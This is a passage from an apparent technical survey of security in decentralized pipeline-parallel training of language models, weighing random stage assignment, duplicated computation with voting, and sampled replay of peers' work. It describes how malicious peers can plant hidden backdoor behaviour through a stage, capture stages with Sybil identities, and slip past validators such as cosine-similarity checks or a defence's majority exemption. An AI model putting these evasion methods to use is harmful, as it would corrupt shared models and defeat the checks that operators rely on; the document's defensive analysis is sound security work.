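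The safety training was also light, with only 500 steps and a learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) one tenth as high as in the fine-tuning. More of it, or a different kind, might have worked better. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes backdoors planted through the training data, not through a pipeline stage. A backdoor from the initial fine-tuning largely disappeared during clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and a later attack on the reward model did not bring it back. But a backdoor planted during the preference training itself was harder to remove and persisted into the reinforcement learning that followed. How long a backdoor lasts therefore seems to depend on when the attacker plants it and what training comes afterwards. It is not yet known whether preference training would also remove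 a backdoor planted from a pipeline stage.

Besides the public base model and the lack of replicas, knowing how the model was divided into stages helped the attacker. Ersoy and colleagues point out that an attacker who did not know the division could prepare for each possible one, with extra work. The attacker also held a quarter of the layers, whereas a middle stage of Pluralis-8B held an eighth of that model's layers on average. The experiment covered only one small model, and nobody has measured how much of the effect would remain after averaging with honest replicas.

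The experiment shows that watching the validation loss is not enough to catch this kind of attack. Gensyn also concludes that verification based on learned patterns "may not provide any security" against it, which goes further than the evidence because the researchers did not run the attack against a system that monitors activations or weights. They list countermeasures as future work.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

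No independent group appears to have repeated any of these experiments by December 2026. Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained models with 1.2 billion and 4 billion parameters, ran one test with 256 peers, and extended others to 30,000 steps. But in all of these tests the defence was on whenever the attackers were active, so they don't measure how much tampering damages a larger model or a longer run without a defence.

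The experiments were much smaller than real training runs. The undefended pretraining runs used about half a billion tokens, less than one for each of the model's parameters. Pluralis-8B had fifteen times as many parameters and trained on about a thousand times as much text, and even that model is small compared with the leading commercial ones. Five thousand steps are too few to tell whether the effects of mild tampering would fade over a long run as the model adapts, or add up.

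The effect of the number of attackers is also unknown. The pretraining losses in the table all come from runs where a quarter of the peers in each middle stage were malicious, and the other two studies had exactly one dishonest stage, so these results don't show how much damage one bad machine among 128 would do. The published results also don't separate damage by the position of the dishonest stage, although the formulas for how errors spread suggest that earlier stages can do more harm. The two studies of disruption kept their attackers in place, so they don't show how well a badly damaged model would recover if the operator found and removed the attackers late.

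Real networks also have many accidental faults, which could hide tampering or add to its effects. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that during Pluralis Research's first public run, which involved more than 1,700 graphics cards, some peers could at times average with only 10% of their fellow replicas. Avraham and colleagues tested such faults on a one-billion-parameter model by removing honest peers from the averaging, without adding dishonest ones. They found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the replicas took part. The experiments with a fixed grid of simulated peers did include attackers, but no accidental faults.

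There is even less evidence about real attackers. Snewin writes that an open system has to assume attackers exist. The first public run checked only whether participants were using unmodified code, so it had no good way to count peers who sent false numbers. The small gap in loss between Pluralis-8B and its reference run makes damage on the scale of the worst attacks very unlikely in the first 27,000 steps. But slow connections, departing peers or a few mildly dishonest peers could all have contributed to that gap. The comparison would probably not have revealed a planted behaviour like the one in the finance experiment.

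## Assigning and routing peers at random

An attacker who owns only a small part of the network can still take over a single stage. Most methods for catching a dishonest replica compare it with the others in its stage, so they fail once the attacker controls half of those replicas. Attackers usually do this through a Sybil attack, in which one party joins under many identities that appear unrelated. An operator can respond by assigning machines to stages at random, which spreads the attacker's machines thinly across the stages.

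### How an attacker captures a stage

Ending the honest majority in a middle stage of Pluralis-8B would have taken eight dishonest volunteer machines, or 13% of the roughly 60 in the run at any time. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the rent of a cloud machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics card at $1.21 an hour, so eight would cost about $230 a day. The run's other hardware requirements would have raised the price somewhat.

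A coordinated majority can also exploit a defence's own rules. In *Sentinel*, if more than half of a stage's peers deviate from the norm at once, the verifier treats this as a natural shift in the data and lets training continue. Five colluding replicas out of eight could use this exemption. In one test, Dolatabadi and colleagues made half of each stage malicious for 30,000 steps and the loss stayed close to that of a clean run, but only one peer attacked at a time. A person who controls several Sybil identities can make them all attack at once.

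To capture a stage, the attacker has to get these machines into the same one, and the difficulty depends on how the network assigns machines to stages. Pluralis Research's admission server sent each newcomer to whichever stage was short of machines. About 15 machines left the run each day, or three per stage. An attacker who could take every vacancy in one stage would have had eight places within three days. Other volunteers wanted those places too, but an attacker who never leaves can take more of them as honest volunteers leave.

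Choosing a stage is even easier for an attacker in SWARM. New peers are supposed to join the stage with the longest queues, but in the procedure that Ryabinin and colleagues published, each peer works out its own stage and then announces itself there. Nothing in the procedure stops an altered client from announcing itself in any other stage. Random assignment therefore needs something other than the peer to draw the stage and enforce the result. IOTA's orchestrator or Agora's admission server could do this, as could trainer nodes that refuse to send batches to a peer in the wrong stage.

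### The odds of an honest majority

If Pluralis Research had assigned its volunteers to stages at random, an attacker with exactly eight of the 60 machines would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all eight into one stage. An attacker with 20 machines, a third of the total, would have had about a 5% chance of capturing a stage.

Those odds are good because the stages were few and large, and the company ran a quarter of each. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a general condition for a network without trusted machines. It has p stages of d replicas each, b of the machines are malicious, and the operator assigns them all at random. With probability at least 1 − ε, every stage has an honest majority if

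b ≤ dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε)).

Here ε is the risk the operator will accept. The first term is half of all the machines, and the second is a margin for bad luck. To derive the margin, let q = b/(dp) be the malicious share of the network. A stage then receives qd malicious machines on average, and it loses its honest majority if it receives d(½ − q) more than that. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random total is likely to stray from its average, bounds the chance of this by exp(−2d(½ − q)²). Multiplying by p bounds the chance that any stage loses its honest majority. Setting that bound equal to ε and solving for b gives the formula.

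The table applies it to 16 stages and a 1% risk. The last column gives the largest number of malicious machines that keeps the risk below 1% under the hypergeometric distribution, which describes assigning a fixed number of machines without replacement.

| Replicas per stage | Machines in all | Malicious machines allowed by the lemma | Allowed by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | none (the bound is −23) | 8 |
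| 16 | 256 | 5 | 38 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 492 | about 550 |

With 16 stages, the lemma's bound is negative until each stage has 15 replicas. Even at 16 replicas it adds nothing, since five malicious machines can't make up half of a stage wherever they are assigned. The lemma becomes useful at around a hundred replicas per stage. With d replicas per stage, the number of extra malicious machines that may land in one stage by chance grows with the square root of d, while the number needed for a majority grows with d. The operator of a smaller network would do better to calculate the odds directly.

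Most of the *Sentinel* experiments use 16 stages with eight replicas each. If 32 of these 128 machines are malicious and all are assigned to stages at random, a given stage has a 10.7% chance of receiving four or more malicious machines, which leaves it without an honest majority. The chance that this happens to at least one stage is 91%, and on average it happens to 1.7 of the 16. A simpler estimate, which gives each machine an independent 25% chance of being malicious, yields 11.4% for a given stage and 86% for at least one. The true figure for at least one stage is higher because the number of malicious machines is fixed, so a stage that receives few of them leaves more for the others.

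Dolatabadi and colleagues avoided this risk in their experiments by fixing the number of malicious peers in each middle stage. Their detection results therefore apply to networks where every stage has an honest majority. If a quarter of the machines are malicious, assigning machines at random to all 16 stages would give every stage an honest majority only about one time in eleven. If the operator runs the first stage and the last two, as in the experiments, and 26 of the other 104 machines are malicious, the chance rises to about one in seven.

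Regrouping the same 128 machines into eight stages of 16 helps much more, reducing the chance that some stage lacks an honest majority from 91% to about 15%. However, each machine then has to hold twice as many layers, which excludes volunteers with smaller GPUs. An operator with plenty of volunteers could instead keep the number of layers per stage small and add replicas to each stage.

### Reassigning peers during the run

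A random draw protects a stage only if the attacker can't simply draw again. Suppose a machine gets a new random stage whenever it leaves and rejoins under a new name, and that places are always free. The attacker picks one of five stages, keeps the machines that land there and has the rest try again. Eight machines need 40 joins on average. If they all retry at the same time, the last one arrives after about 13 rounds. What was a one-in-a-million event on a single draw now only takes patience. (The same trick of rejoining lets an attacker collect the weights of one stage after another.)

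A waiting period, such as IOTA's wait for the next full synchronization, slows this down. The attacker above would need 13 hours if there were one round an hour, and almost two weeks if there were one a day.

Periodic reassignment does more, because it scatters the machines that the attacker has gathered over time and ends captures that happened by luck. It might also hinder the gradual hidden-behaviour attack that Ersoy and colleagues tested, although nobody has tried this in an experiment.

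But each reshuffle also gives the attacker another chance to capture a stage. If the risk is 1% each time, reshuffling daily for 40 days carries a 33% chance of at least one capture. In the network where a quarter of the machines are malicious, reshuffling only changes which one or two stages the attacker holds. So reassignment makes captures shorter but not rarer, and even a short capture can be long enough for crude sabotage. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks damage training within a few steps.

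A machine that moves to another stage has to download that stage's weights and optimizer state. A middle stage of Pluralis-8B held about a billion weights. With two optimizer values per weight and four bytes per number, the download is 12 gigabytes, which takes eight minutes on a 200-megabit connection. Moving daily would take up about 0.6% of a machine's time, and moving hourly would take up 13%. If all twelve volunteers in a stage moved at once, the stage's four company machines would each have to send 36 gigabytes to the new volunteers, which would take at least 24 minutes at the same speed.

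Moving a few machines at a time avoids this congestion. In SWARM, one peer moves every five minutes while the others keep working. IOTA could move more machines at once during each full synchronization, when its miners already share their uncompressed weights and optimizer states. A peer that moves should compare copies from several replicas before using them, since each move is another chance to receive false weights.

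An operator who switches to random assignment still has to keep the stages balanced. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated a pipeline using 32 hours of records of cheap cloud machines joining and leaving. Without rebalancing, the pipeline reached 83% of the best possible speed overall and only 45% in the last hour. Moving one peer every five minutes raised the overall figure to 96%. A sensible compromise would be to use queue lengths to choose which stage gets another machine, and a random draw to choose the machine. A dishonest peer could still exaggerate its queue to attract another machine, but it could no longer arrange for that machine to be an accomplice.

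Protecting the weights can conflict with protecting the training. Each time a peer moves to another stage, it receives that stage's weights, which is undesirable in a network meant to keep participants from extracting the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes assigning machines at random and suggests, as a stricter option, confining each participant to a single stage. The stricter option would put all of a large volunteer's machines in the same stage. Someone who openly registered eight machines could then hold half of a sixteen-replica stage without a Sybil attack, so the rule would need a cap on each participant's machines per stage.

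The design also hides from each machine which stage it holds. This makes a stage harder to target, but two colluding machines could probably tell whether they share a stage by comparing weights.

### Random routes between stages

Stochastic wiring, SWARM's practice of choosing a new route for each batch, can also help find a dishonest peer. If the same machines always form the same pipeline, they all handle the same spoiled batches, and the final loss can't show which of them is to blame. When routes change, each machine handles a different set of batches, so its record of losses can be compared with those of other machines.

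If a pipeline has 14 stages and 5% of the peers are malicious and spoil every batch they handle, 49% of an honest peer's batches will also be spoiled, by attackers in the other 13 stages. After ten batches, fewer than one honest peer in a thousand would have seen only spoiled batches. With 13 stages and a malicious share of 25%, 97% of an honest peer's batches are spoiled, and it takes about 215 batches to separate honest from malicious peers equally well.

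This only works if the tampering shows in the loss and the last-stage peers report it honestly. A peer that spoils one batch in twenty would be much harder to identify, and a planted behaviour might not affect the loss. CLASP, IOTA's planned method for assigning credit, uses the same idea. It samples routes and estimates how the model's progress changes when one miner is removed or replaced. Quinque and colleagues left it out of the first release.

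Every batch has to cross every stage, so changing the route doesn't keep batches away from attackers. If 5% of the traffic in each of 14 stages goes through malicious peers, the chance that a batch meets at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. With five stages it would be 23%, which is another reason to prefer fewer, larger stages.

Fixed routes would sometimes contain the damage better than random ones. Suppose each of the 14 stages has 20 replicas, one of them malicious. The attackers spoil only 5% of the batches if they all sit in the same fixed pipeline, but 70% if each sits in a different one. With random routes, they spoil about 51%, and the spoiled batches reach all the peers. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that this spread can also mislead a monitoring system. An undetected attacker can distort the averages that the trainers use as a reference, until the trainers accuse all the honest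 peers in a stage. In a fixed grid, the false accusations would at worst cover one pipeline.

The routes in SWARM aren't evenly random either, since faster peers receive more batches. If two of a stage's eight replicas are malicious and answer three times as fast as the others, they handle half of the stage's traffic. When a quarter of the network is malicious, random assignment puts two or more attackers in 64% of the stages. The lemma is based on the number of machines rather than their share of the traffic, so it doesn't cover this way of capturing a stage.

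A peer can't choose its stage by being fast. A fast peer tends to have a short queue, so SWARM may move it more often, but always to the busiest stage. An attacker who wants a particular stage has to send false queue reports or ignore the procedure.

Newcomers get an even larger advantage than fast peers. Trainers favour the peer with the smallest total processing time, and in the published pseudocode a new peer starts near zero. If a trainer has recorded 600 seconds for each of the other replicas and the newcomer takes one second per batch, the newcomer receives roughly the next 600 batches that trainer sends to the stage. A banned peer that announces itself again also restarts near zero, so a dishonest peer could gain traffic by getting itself banned. An operator can remove this advantage by starting newcomers at the same total as the other replicas.

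### Making identities expensive

Random assignment spreads an attacker's machines out, but it can't help if most of the machines belong to the attacker. The operator therefore has to require some resource, such as money or computation, for each extra identity.

By itself, a hardware test at admission shows only that a machine had a suitable card at that moment. An attacker could use one card to pass the test for several identities in turn, then have them send made-up numbers, which can be produced without a card. Testing every machine at the same unannounced time would force the attacker to have a card for each identity. The attacker could still rent the cards and, in a network that pays for work, earn back part of the rent by having the identities compute honestly until the attack. A deposit that the operator can confiscate raises the cost of an attack further.

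Another option is to check participants' identities. Long and colleagues object that central authentication and cryptographic protections both add constraints and would be prohibitively expensive at scale. Their objection is convincing for heavy cryptography, such as computing on encrypted data, but less so for ordinary accounts. Pluralis Research's own admission server handled 330 volunteer machines, although it did not establish who owned them. The greater drawback of checking identities is that it makes training less open, because someone has to decide who may join.

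The operator can also run some of the replicas. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe a 40-stage network with one operator-run machine and seven volunteers in each stage, mainly so that training can continue when volunteers leave. An attacker who controls four of the seven volunteers in a stage still ends its honest majority. If the operator ran more than half of every stage, false identities could not end the honest majority, but volunteers would supply less than half of the machines.

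## Duplicating every stage and comparing outputs

Random assignment can help give each stage an honest majority, but the operator still has to find out which machines are sending false numbers. The most direct way is to have several machines do the same work and compare their results. This also slows training the most, because every machine that repeats a passage could have been processing a new one.

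### From two copies to a vote

Suppose a trainer node sends the same activation to two replicas of stage 2 with identical weights. Their outputs match if both replicas are honest. If one is dishonest, the outputs differ, but the trainer can't tell which is false, so it has to discard the passage or try a third replica.

If three machines run each stage from the start, the trainer can use the output that at least two of them return and continue training. Two colluding machines can still win this vote by returning the same false output. A vote that withstands f colluders needs 2f + 1 machines, so that the f + 1 honest ones outnumber them. Detecting the tampering takes only f + 1 machines, because at least one will be honest and return a different output. The trainer must also compare the activation gradients in the backward pass.

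| Machines per passage | One dishonest machine | Two colluding machines | Computation | Direct transfers between two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false output passes | – | 1× | 1 |
| 2 | outputs differ, culprit unknown | false output passes | 2× | 4 |
| 3 | honest output wins | false output wins | 3× | 9 |
| 5 | honest output wins | honest output wins | 5× | 25 |

The last column applies to networks where stage peers send activations directly to one another. Each receiving machine has to count the votes itself, so it needs every sender's output. A three-way vote would raise the traffic across each stage boundary from about 6.7 megabits per passage, the size of the compressed activations in Pluralis-8B, to about 60 megabits. If a trusted trainer counts the votes instead, the traffic only triples.

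Most of the senders could save traffic by sending a hash, a short fingerprint of their output, instead of the full output. But hashes match only if the outputs are identical to the last bit, and *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) explains that graphics cards running the same computation can return slightly different numbers.

Duplicating a stage can increase or reduce delay. If each machine independently has a 90% chance of replying within a second, two machines both do so 81% of the time. With three, at least two reply within a second 97% of the time, and the trainer can move on as soon as two outputs match, so three honest machines can be faster than one. A trainer could also pass on the first output immediately and compare the others later, as long as it finishes comparing them before the backward pass, when the machines first compute weight gradients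 from the passage.

### Why ordinary replicas can't vote

Pipeline training already has several machines per stage, but these replicas process different passages, so their outputs can't be compared. To vote on three passages, three replicas would each have to process all three, which takes three turns instead of one. A stage with sixteen replicas could form five groups of three, with one machine left over, and would process five passages at a time instead of sixteen.

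The machines in a group also need the same weights. Agora's replicas have slightly different weights, so two honest replicas return different outputs for the same passage. A verifier could allow for this difference, but an attacker could then hide small changes within the allowance.

Members of a permanent group that always processes the same passages would stay much closer together, because they would compute nearly the same updates. But volunteers come and go, and each replacement would need an exact copy of another member's weights and optimizer state, which Agora's procedure for newcomers does not provide. Avraham and colleagues have volunteers start from a stored checkpoint. If it is more than three steps old, the newcomer spends 400 steps absorbing the other replicas' averaged weights and another 100 rebuilding its optimizer state. These 500 steps take about eight hours at the average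 pace of Pluralis-8B and leave the newcomer close to the other replicas but not identical to them. A machine that misses part of an averaging round also keeps its own values for that part, so even an established group could drift apart.

### A copy of the previous stage

Lu and colleagues designed a form of duplication for networks with only one machine per stage. Each machine holds its own layers and a copy of the previous stage's layers. In a four-stage model, stage 3 checks stage 2 as follows:

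1. Stage 2 sends stage 3 its output, h₂, together with the input it worked from, h₁.
2. Stage 1 also sends h₁ directly to stage 3, over a link that skips stage 2.
3. Stage 3 checks that the two versions of h₁ are the same.
4. Stage 3 runs its copy of stage 2's layers on h₁ and checks that the result equals h₂.
5. If both checks pass, stage 3 runs its own layers on h₂. If either fails, it alerts the organiser.

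The link that skips a stage prevents stage 2 from substituting a false input. Without it, stage 2 could replace h₁ with zeros, run its layers correctly on them, and send stage 3 both the zeros and the result. The output would be correct for that input, but neither would have anything to do with the passage.

Each stage now sends its input and output to the next stage and its output to the stage after that, so it sends three activations instead of one.

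An alarm doesn't identify the culprit. If stage 5 of a longer pipeline raises one, stage 4 may have falsified its output, stage 3 may have sent different activations to stages 4 and 5, or stage 5 may have raised a false alarm. Lu and colleagues therefore add a trusted central server that relays all activations. Stage 3 then submits its output only once, so it can't send two versions, and only stages 4 and 5 remain under suspicion. Their system skips both for that passage.

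They describe these checks only for the forward pass and write that the backward pass mirrors it. Taken literally, this would require a machine to hold three stages' layers instead of two, because activation gradients arrive from the following stage and checking them on arrival requires a copy of that stage's layers. Two would be enough if the central server also sent the machine the activation gradients that the previous stage produced. Stage 3, for example, already has h₁, g₂ and a copy of stage 2's layers, which is everything it needs to recompute g₁.

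### What 100% detection assumes

Lu and colleagues claim that their checks detect any tampering with 100% probability, within the same training iteration. They base this figure on a logical argument, and their experiments examine how well training continues after an alarm, not how reliably the alarm works. The argument depends on four conditions:

- Only one stage is malicious.
- The first and last stages are honest.
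- Every copy has the same weights as the original throughout training.
- The copy and the original return exactly the same numbers for the same input.

Collusion between adjacent stages breaks the first condition. Suppose one person owns stages 2 and 3. Stage 2 sends random numbers in place of h₂, and stage 3 doesn't report them and runs its layers correctly on them. Stage 4 receives the same random numbers from both stages, and its copy of stage 3's layers reproduces h₃, so both of its checks pass. The central server doesn't help, because no other machine has a copy of stage 2's layers.

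This matters more in a large open network than in the single pipeline Lu and colleagues considered. If a quarter of the peers are malicious, routes are random and 13 stages are open to attackers, about 48% of passages go through two malicious peers in a row. The attackers would still have to recognise each other, which is easy if one person runs them all.

Keeping the copies identical is difficult even without collusion. The weights change at every training step, and Lu and colleagues do not explain how the copy receives each change. Stage 2 could send its new weights to stage 3 after every step. For a middle stage of Pluralis-8B, that would be about 4 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send on a 200-megabit-per-second connection, while the run's average step took 58 seconds.

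Sending the weights would also weaken the check, because a peer planting a hidden behaviour, as in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, could send its altered weights to the checker. The checker's results would then match the peer's.

It would be safer for stage 3 to compute the copy's updates itself, from the same activations and activation gradients that stage 2 received. Any change stage 2 made on its own would then make its weights differ from the copy's, and even small changes would add up because the copy would never adopt them. This requires stage 3 to repeat the backward pass and optimizer step as well as the forward pass, and nobody appears to have tested it against a planted behaviour.

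### How much training slows down

Dolatabadi and colleagues give a throughput of 6,483 tokens per second for duplication and 12,966 for Sentinel, their own monitoring method. They calculated the duplication figure without running Lu and colleagues' system. They assume a network of 320 workers in which 160 train the model and the other 160 repeat their work, so duplication has exactly half of Sentinel's throughput. By the same reasoning, a three-way vote would process 4,322 tokens per second.

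The comparison also lists perfect detection for duplication. In its figures for Sentinel, 91.9% of the flagged peers were malicious, and Sentinel flagged 87.2% of the malicious peers. Those percentages come from an experiment, while the perfect score for duplication assumes that all of Lu and colleagues' conditions hold.

Repeating all the work would roughly halve training speed, but repeating only the forward pass would slow it less. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. If the forward pass takes one unit, training on a passage takes three, and repeating the forward pass adds a fourth. Throughput then falls by 25%, before counting the extra traffic. In Agora, workers already rerun the forward pass before the backward pass, so the extra unit would bring the total from four to five and reduce throughput by 20%.

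The closest measurements come from *Bamboo* (Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a system for training on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment. Each machine holds a copy of the next stage's layers and repeats that stage's forward pass, so it can take over if its neighbour disappears. For BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, repeating the forward passes made each training iteration take 20% longer, and repeating the backward passes too made it take 72% longer. Throughput therefore fell by about 17% and 42%. Repeating the forward passes also required about 1.5 times as much GPU memory, which is a serious problem for volunteers whose cards barely fit one stage.

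A checking system on home connections would probably lose more speed than this. Bamboo saves time by doing much of the repeated work while machines wait for their neighbours. Agora's operators add trainers until the workers rarely have to wait, which leaves less idle time to use. Bamboo's copies also need no extra activations, since each machine already produces the next stage's input. Lu and colleagues drew on Bamboo but put the copy on the following stage, so that a machine can check an activation before using it. Their system therefore has to send the input along with the output.

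Bamboo never compares a copy's output with the original's, so its copies don't protect against dishonest machines. The copies also can't keep the pipeline going if two neighbouring stages disappear at once, a weakness similar to collusion between adjacent stages. Bamboo reduces this risk by renting neighbouring machines in different data-centre zones. In one day of records from Amazon's cloud, machines disappeared on 127 occasions, 120 of which affected only one zone. The operator of a volunteer network could similarly give neighbouring stages to different owners, but one attacker could use false identities to pose as several owners.

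### Voting in other systems

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) describes a more developed form of voting for data-parallel training. A trusted server divides the machines into random groups and gives every machine in a group the same batch. Each group votes on the weight gradient, and the server replaces the result with zeros if there is no majority. The server then collects the winning gradients into larger sets, averages each set, and applies robust aggregation to the averages.

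The number of false gradients that win a vote falls exponentially as the groups get larger, while computation grows only in proportion to group size. Voting is therefore very effective when few machines are malicious. If 5% are malicious, a random group of three has a malicious majority 0.7% of the time and a group of five 0.1%. If 25% are malicious, the figures are 16% and 10%, so adding two machines to each group helps much less.

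The replicas of a pipeline stage could vote on their weight gradients in this way, provided they all received the same activations and activation gradients. Voting on the stage's output is riskier. In Rajput and colleagues' design, robust aggregation after the vote can still remove a false gradient that wins, because it is only one of many. In a pipeline, the next stage uses the winning activation immediately. The correct output also has to win the vote at every stage of a passage. With 13 stages, groups of three and colluding attackers, the attackers would win at least one vote in about 9% of passages if they made up 5% of the machines, and in 89% if they made up 25%.

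No training system from 2025 or 2026 appears to check stage outputs by voting. IOTA (Quinque et al.) comes closest, but its validators rerun the work of one randomly chosen miner at a time. It uses redundancy only when miners merge their weights.

Voting is more developed in inference, where machines run a finished model. In *VeriLLM* (2025), randomly chosen committees vote on whether another machine's results are correct. Members must commit to their answers before seeing anyone else's, which prevents copying. A training network would need the same rule. IOTA's miners upload activations to storage that others can read, so a machine assigned to repeat another's work could download the first machine's answer and submit it.

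If attackers control a committee, a participant can appeal once to a newly drawn one. According to the game-theoretic analysis in *VeriLLM*, this option is enough to make honest voting the only stable strategy, as long as most verifiers in the network are honest. Appeals would be harder to arrange during training. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so a new committee can repeat the computation at any time. But in a training run like Pluralis-8B, the weights change about once a minute, so someone would have to store the version the disputed machine used.

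## Rechecking a sample of the work

If peers store old versions of their weights, the operator no longer has to duplicate every passage. A verifier can instead rerun a few randomly chosen pieces of a peer's past work and compare the results. The computation needed depends mainly on how much work the verifier reruns, so checking 1% takes far less than duplicating everything. However, the verifier will miss some tampering and may discover the rest late.

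### What a peer has to log

To rerun one training step of a middle stage, a verifier needs:

- the activations and activation gradients the peer received, in the order it processed them
- the peer's weights and optimizer state at the start of the step
- any averages the peer received from other replicas
- settings such as the learning rate, the numerical precision and the random seeds.

The verifier can then compute what the peer should have sent in each direction, and the weights and optimizer state it should have ended with.

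Rechecking depends on the starting state because training has no single correct result. Two runs from different random weights end in different but equally valid models (*SciCheck*, 2026). But a few steps from a fixed starting state, with a fixed order of batches, are reproducible apart from small rounding differences.

The peer must publish a hash of its log before it learns which part the verifier will check. Otherwise it could compute only that part correctly. The neighbouring stages should also sign what they send, so that the peer can't log a false input.

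In Pluralis-8B, each of a stage's sixteen replicas handled about 128 passages per step. Saving the compressed activations and activation gradients that one replica received would take up about 214 megabytes per step, or 320 gigabytes a day. A snapshot of a middle stage's weights and optimizer state takes up another 12 gigabytes, so saving one at every step would add 18 terabytes a day. Saving one every 100 steps would reduce that to 180 gigabytes a day, but a verifier might then have to replay up to 100 steps to check the last of them, which could take 97 minutes at that run's pace.

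### How likely a spot check is to catch tampering

Suppose the verifier rechecks each step with probability q, independently of the others. It misses a given tampered step with probability 1 − q, and it misses all of n tampered steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Tampered steps | 1% rechecked | 5% rechecked | 10% rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
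| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that rerunning a tampered step always reveals the tampering. If a rerun reveals it only half the time, the chance of catching a peer that tampers with 100 steps falls from 63% to 39% when 1% of steps are rechecked. These figures are also for a single peer. If six peers each tamper with 100 steps, the chance of catching all six is about 6%, even if reruns always reveal tampering.

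The verifier must also choose the steps it checks independently of one another. Suppose it divides the run into blocks of 100 steps and replays a random 1% of the blocks. A peer that spreads 100 tampered steps over 100 blocks has a 63% chance of being caught, but one that puts them all in the same block has a 1% chance.

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some attacks damage training within a few steps. Their objection holds when the aim is to stop sabotage. To have a 95% chance of catching an attacker within five steps, a verifier would have to recheck 45% of all steps, which is close to duplicating the work. The objection is weaker when a peer fakes its work for pay, because that peer gains little unless it keeps faking. A verifier that rechecks 1% of steps has a 95% chance of catching it within 300 steps, or about five hours at the pace of Pluralis-8B, and the operator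 can then penalise it.

Sampling passages instead of whole steps would help against sabotage and take about the same computation. If a peer falsifies all 128 of its passages in a step, a verifier that rechecks 1% of passages has a 72% chance of catching it in that step. To recheck them in time, the verifier needs the peer's current weights, which take longer than a step to send. A replica run by the operator could do the checking with its own weights if the weights of a stage's replicas stay similar enough.

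### How IOTA's validators follow a miner

In IOTA, the validator spot-checks one randomly chosen miner for the whole period between two full synchronizations. It copies the miner's weights and optimizer state at the first synchronization, then reruns the miner's forward and backward passes. By the next synchronization, the validator's weights and optimizer state should nearly match the miner's. Quinque and colleagues note that honest miners can deviate slightly, for example if one side skipped an activation.

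Following a miner takes about as much computation as mining, so one validator per hundred miners gives an audit rate of about 1%. The first version of IOTA uses the shortest possible monitoring period so that each validator can check more miners. Simulations by Quinque and colleagues suggest synchronizing several times an hour. With a synchronization every 20 minutes, a validator could follow 72 miners a day. But if a miner cheats in only one of these periods, a validator can catch it only by following it during that period.

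The validator compares its results with the miner's by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

This test is weak on its own because it ignores size. A miner could multiply every activation gradient by 1,000 and still score a perfect 1, even though its passages would then outweigh everyone else's in the earlier stages. Comparing the magnitudes of the two lists as well would catch this.

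Cosine similarity can also be high when the damage is serious. Flipping a random 1% of the signs in an activation gives a score of about 0.98, yet in experiments by Dolatabadi and colleagues it raised the final loss from 3.82 to 4.67. A validator that accepted anything above 0.95 would accept the altered activation. Quinque and colleagues report no measured detection rates for their replay, so it is hard to say how well the replay works in practice.

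### Catching altered weights

A verifier that only compares outputs can miss a peer that has tampered with its own weights. Suppose a stage multiplies its input by a single weight, 2.00. An honest training step would change the weight to 2.01, but the peer changes it to 2.10. For an input of 3, the peer then sends 6.30. A verifier that copies the peer's weight also gets 6.30, so the peer passes. A verifier that recomputes the update from 2.00 gets 2.01 and detects the tampering.

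The verifier therefore has to check the history of updates. *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) describes a way to do this when an outside company fine-tunes a model for a client. The company saves its weights and optimizer state at regular intervals. Each snapshot is the end of one interval and the start of the next. The first must match the agreed starting model, and the last must match the delivered model. This means a false weight can only enter during an interval, where a replay can find it.

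A pipeline stage's weights also change when replicas average them with one another, so whoever computes the average would need to sign it. Otherwise a peer could pass off its own change to the weights as part of an average.

IOTA checks only part of this history. Its validator starts from a copy of the miner's state and recomputes the updates while it follows that miner. The copy already contains any changes the miner made earlier, although merging with other miners will have diluted those changes.

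Sampling is also less effective against altered weights than against false activations. A peer that sends false activations has to keep sending them, but a changed weight can stay changed after a single dishonest step. At a 1% rate, the verifier has a 99% chance of missing that step, and every later step will look honest. If the peer spread the change over 300 steps, as a gradual attack like the one by Ersoy and colleagues might, the verifier would have a 95% chance of rechecking at least one of them. But the smaller change in each step would be easier to mistake for a rounding difference.

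A peer can also tamper with its optimizer state. AdamW uses running averages of past gradients to decide each update, so false averages can push the weights in a chosen direction even if the peer applies the update rule correctly. Su and colleagues include the optimizer state in their replay but exclude attacks aimed directly at it from their study.

Another approach is to keep the official weights outside the peer's control. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the weights and optimizer state are held in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The graphics card computes weight gradients, and the environment secretly chooses which ones to recompute. The environment is much slower than the card, so the checks have to be rare. The operator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

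### Why honest machines get different results

Computers store most fractions and large numbers approximately and round after almost every operation, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first, then adding 1, gives 1. A graphics card splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different card models split it differently.

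*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different platforms also produce different random numbers from the same seed. The deterministic mode in most machine-learning software makes a machine repeat its own results, but doesn't make them match the results from another model of card.

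A network can respond by forcing every machine to produce identical results or by accepting small differences.

### Verde and RepOps: making results identical

If honest machines always produce identical results, a referee can settle disputes with little computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the same training job to two or more machines and guarantees a correct result if at least one is honest. Its referee would resolve the mismatches that running a stage on two machines can only detect.

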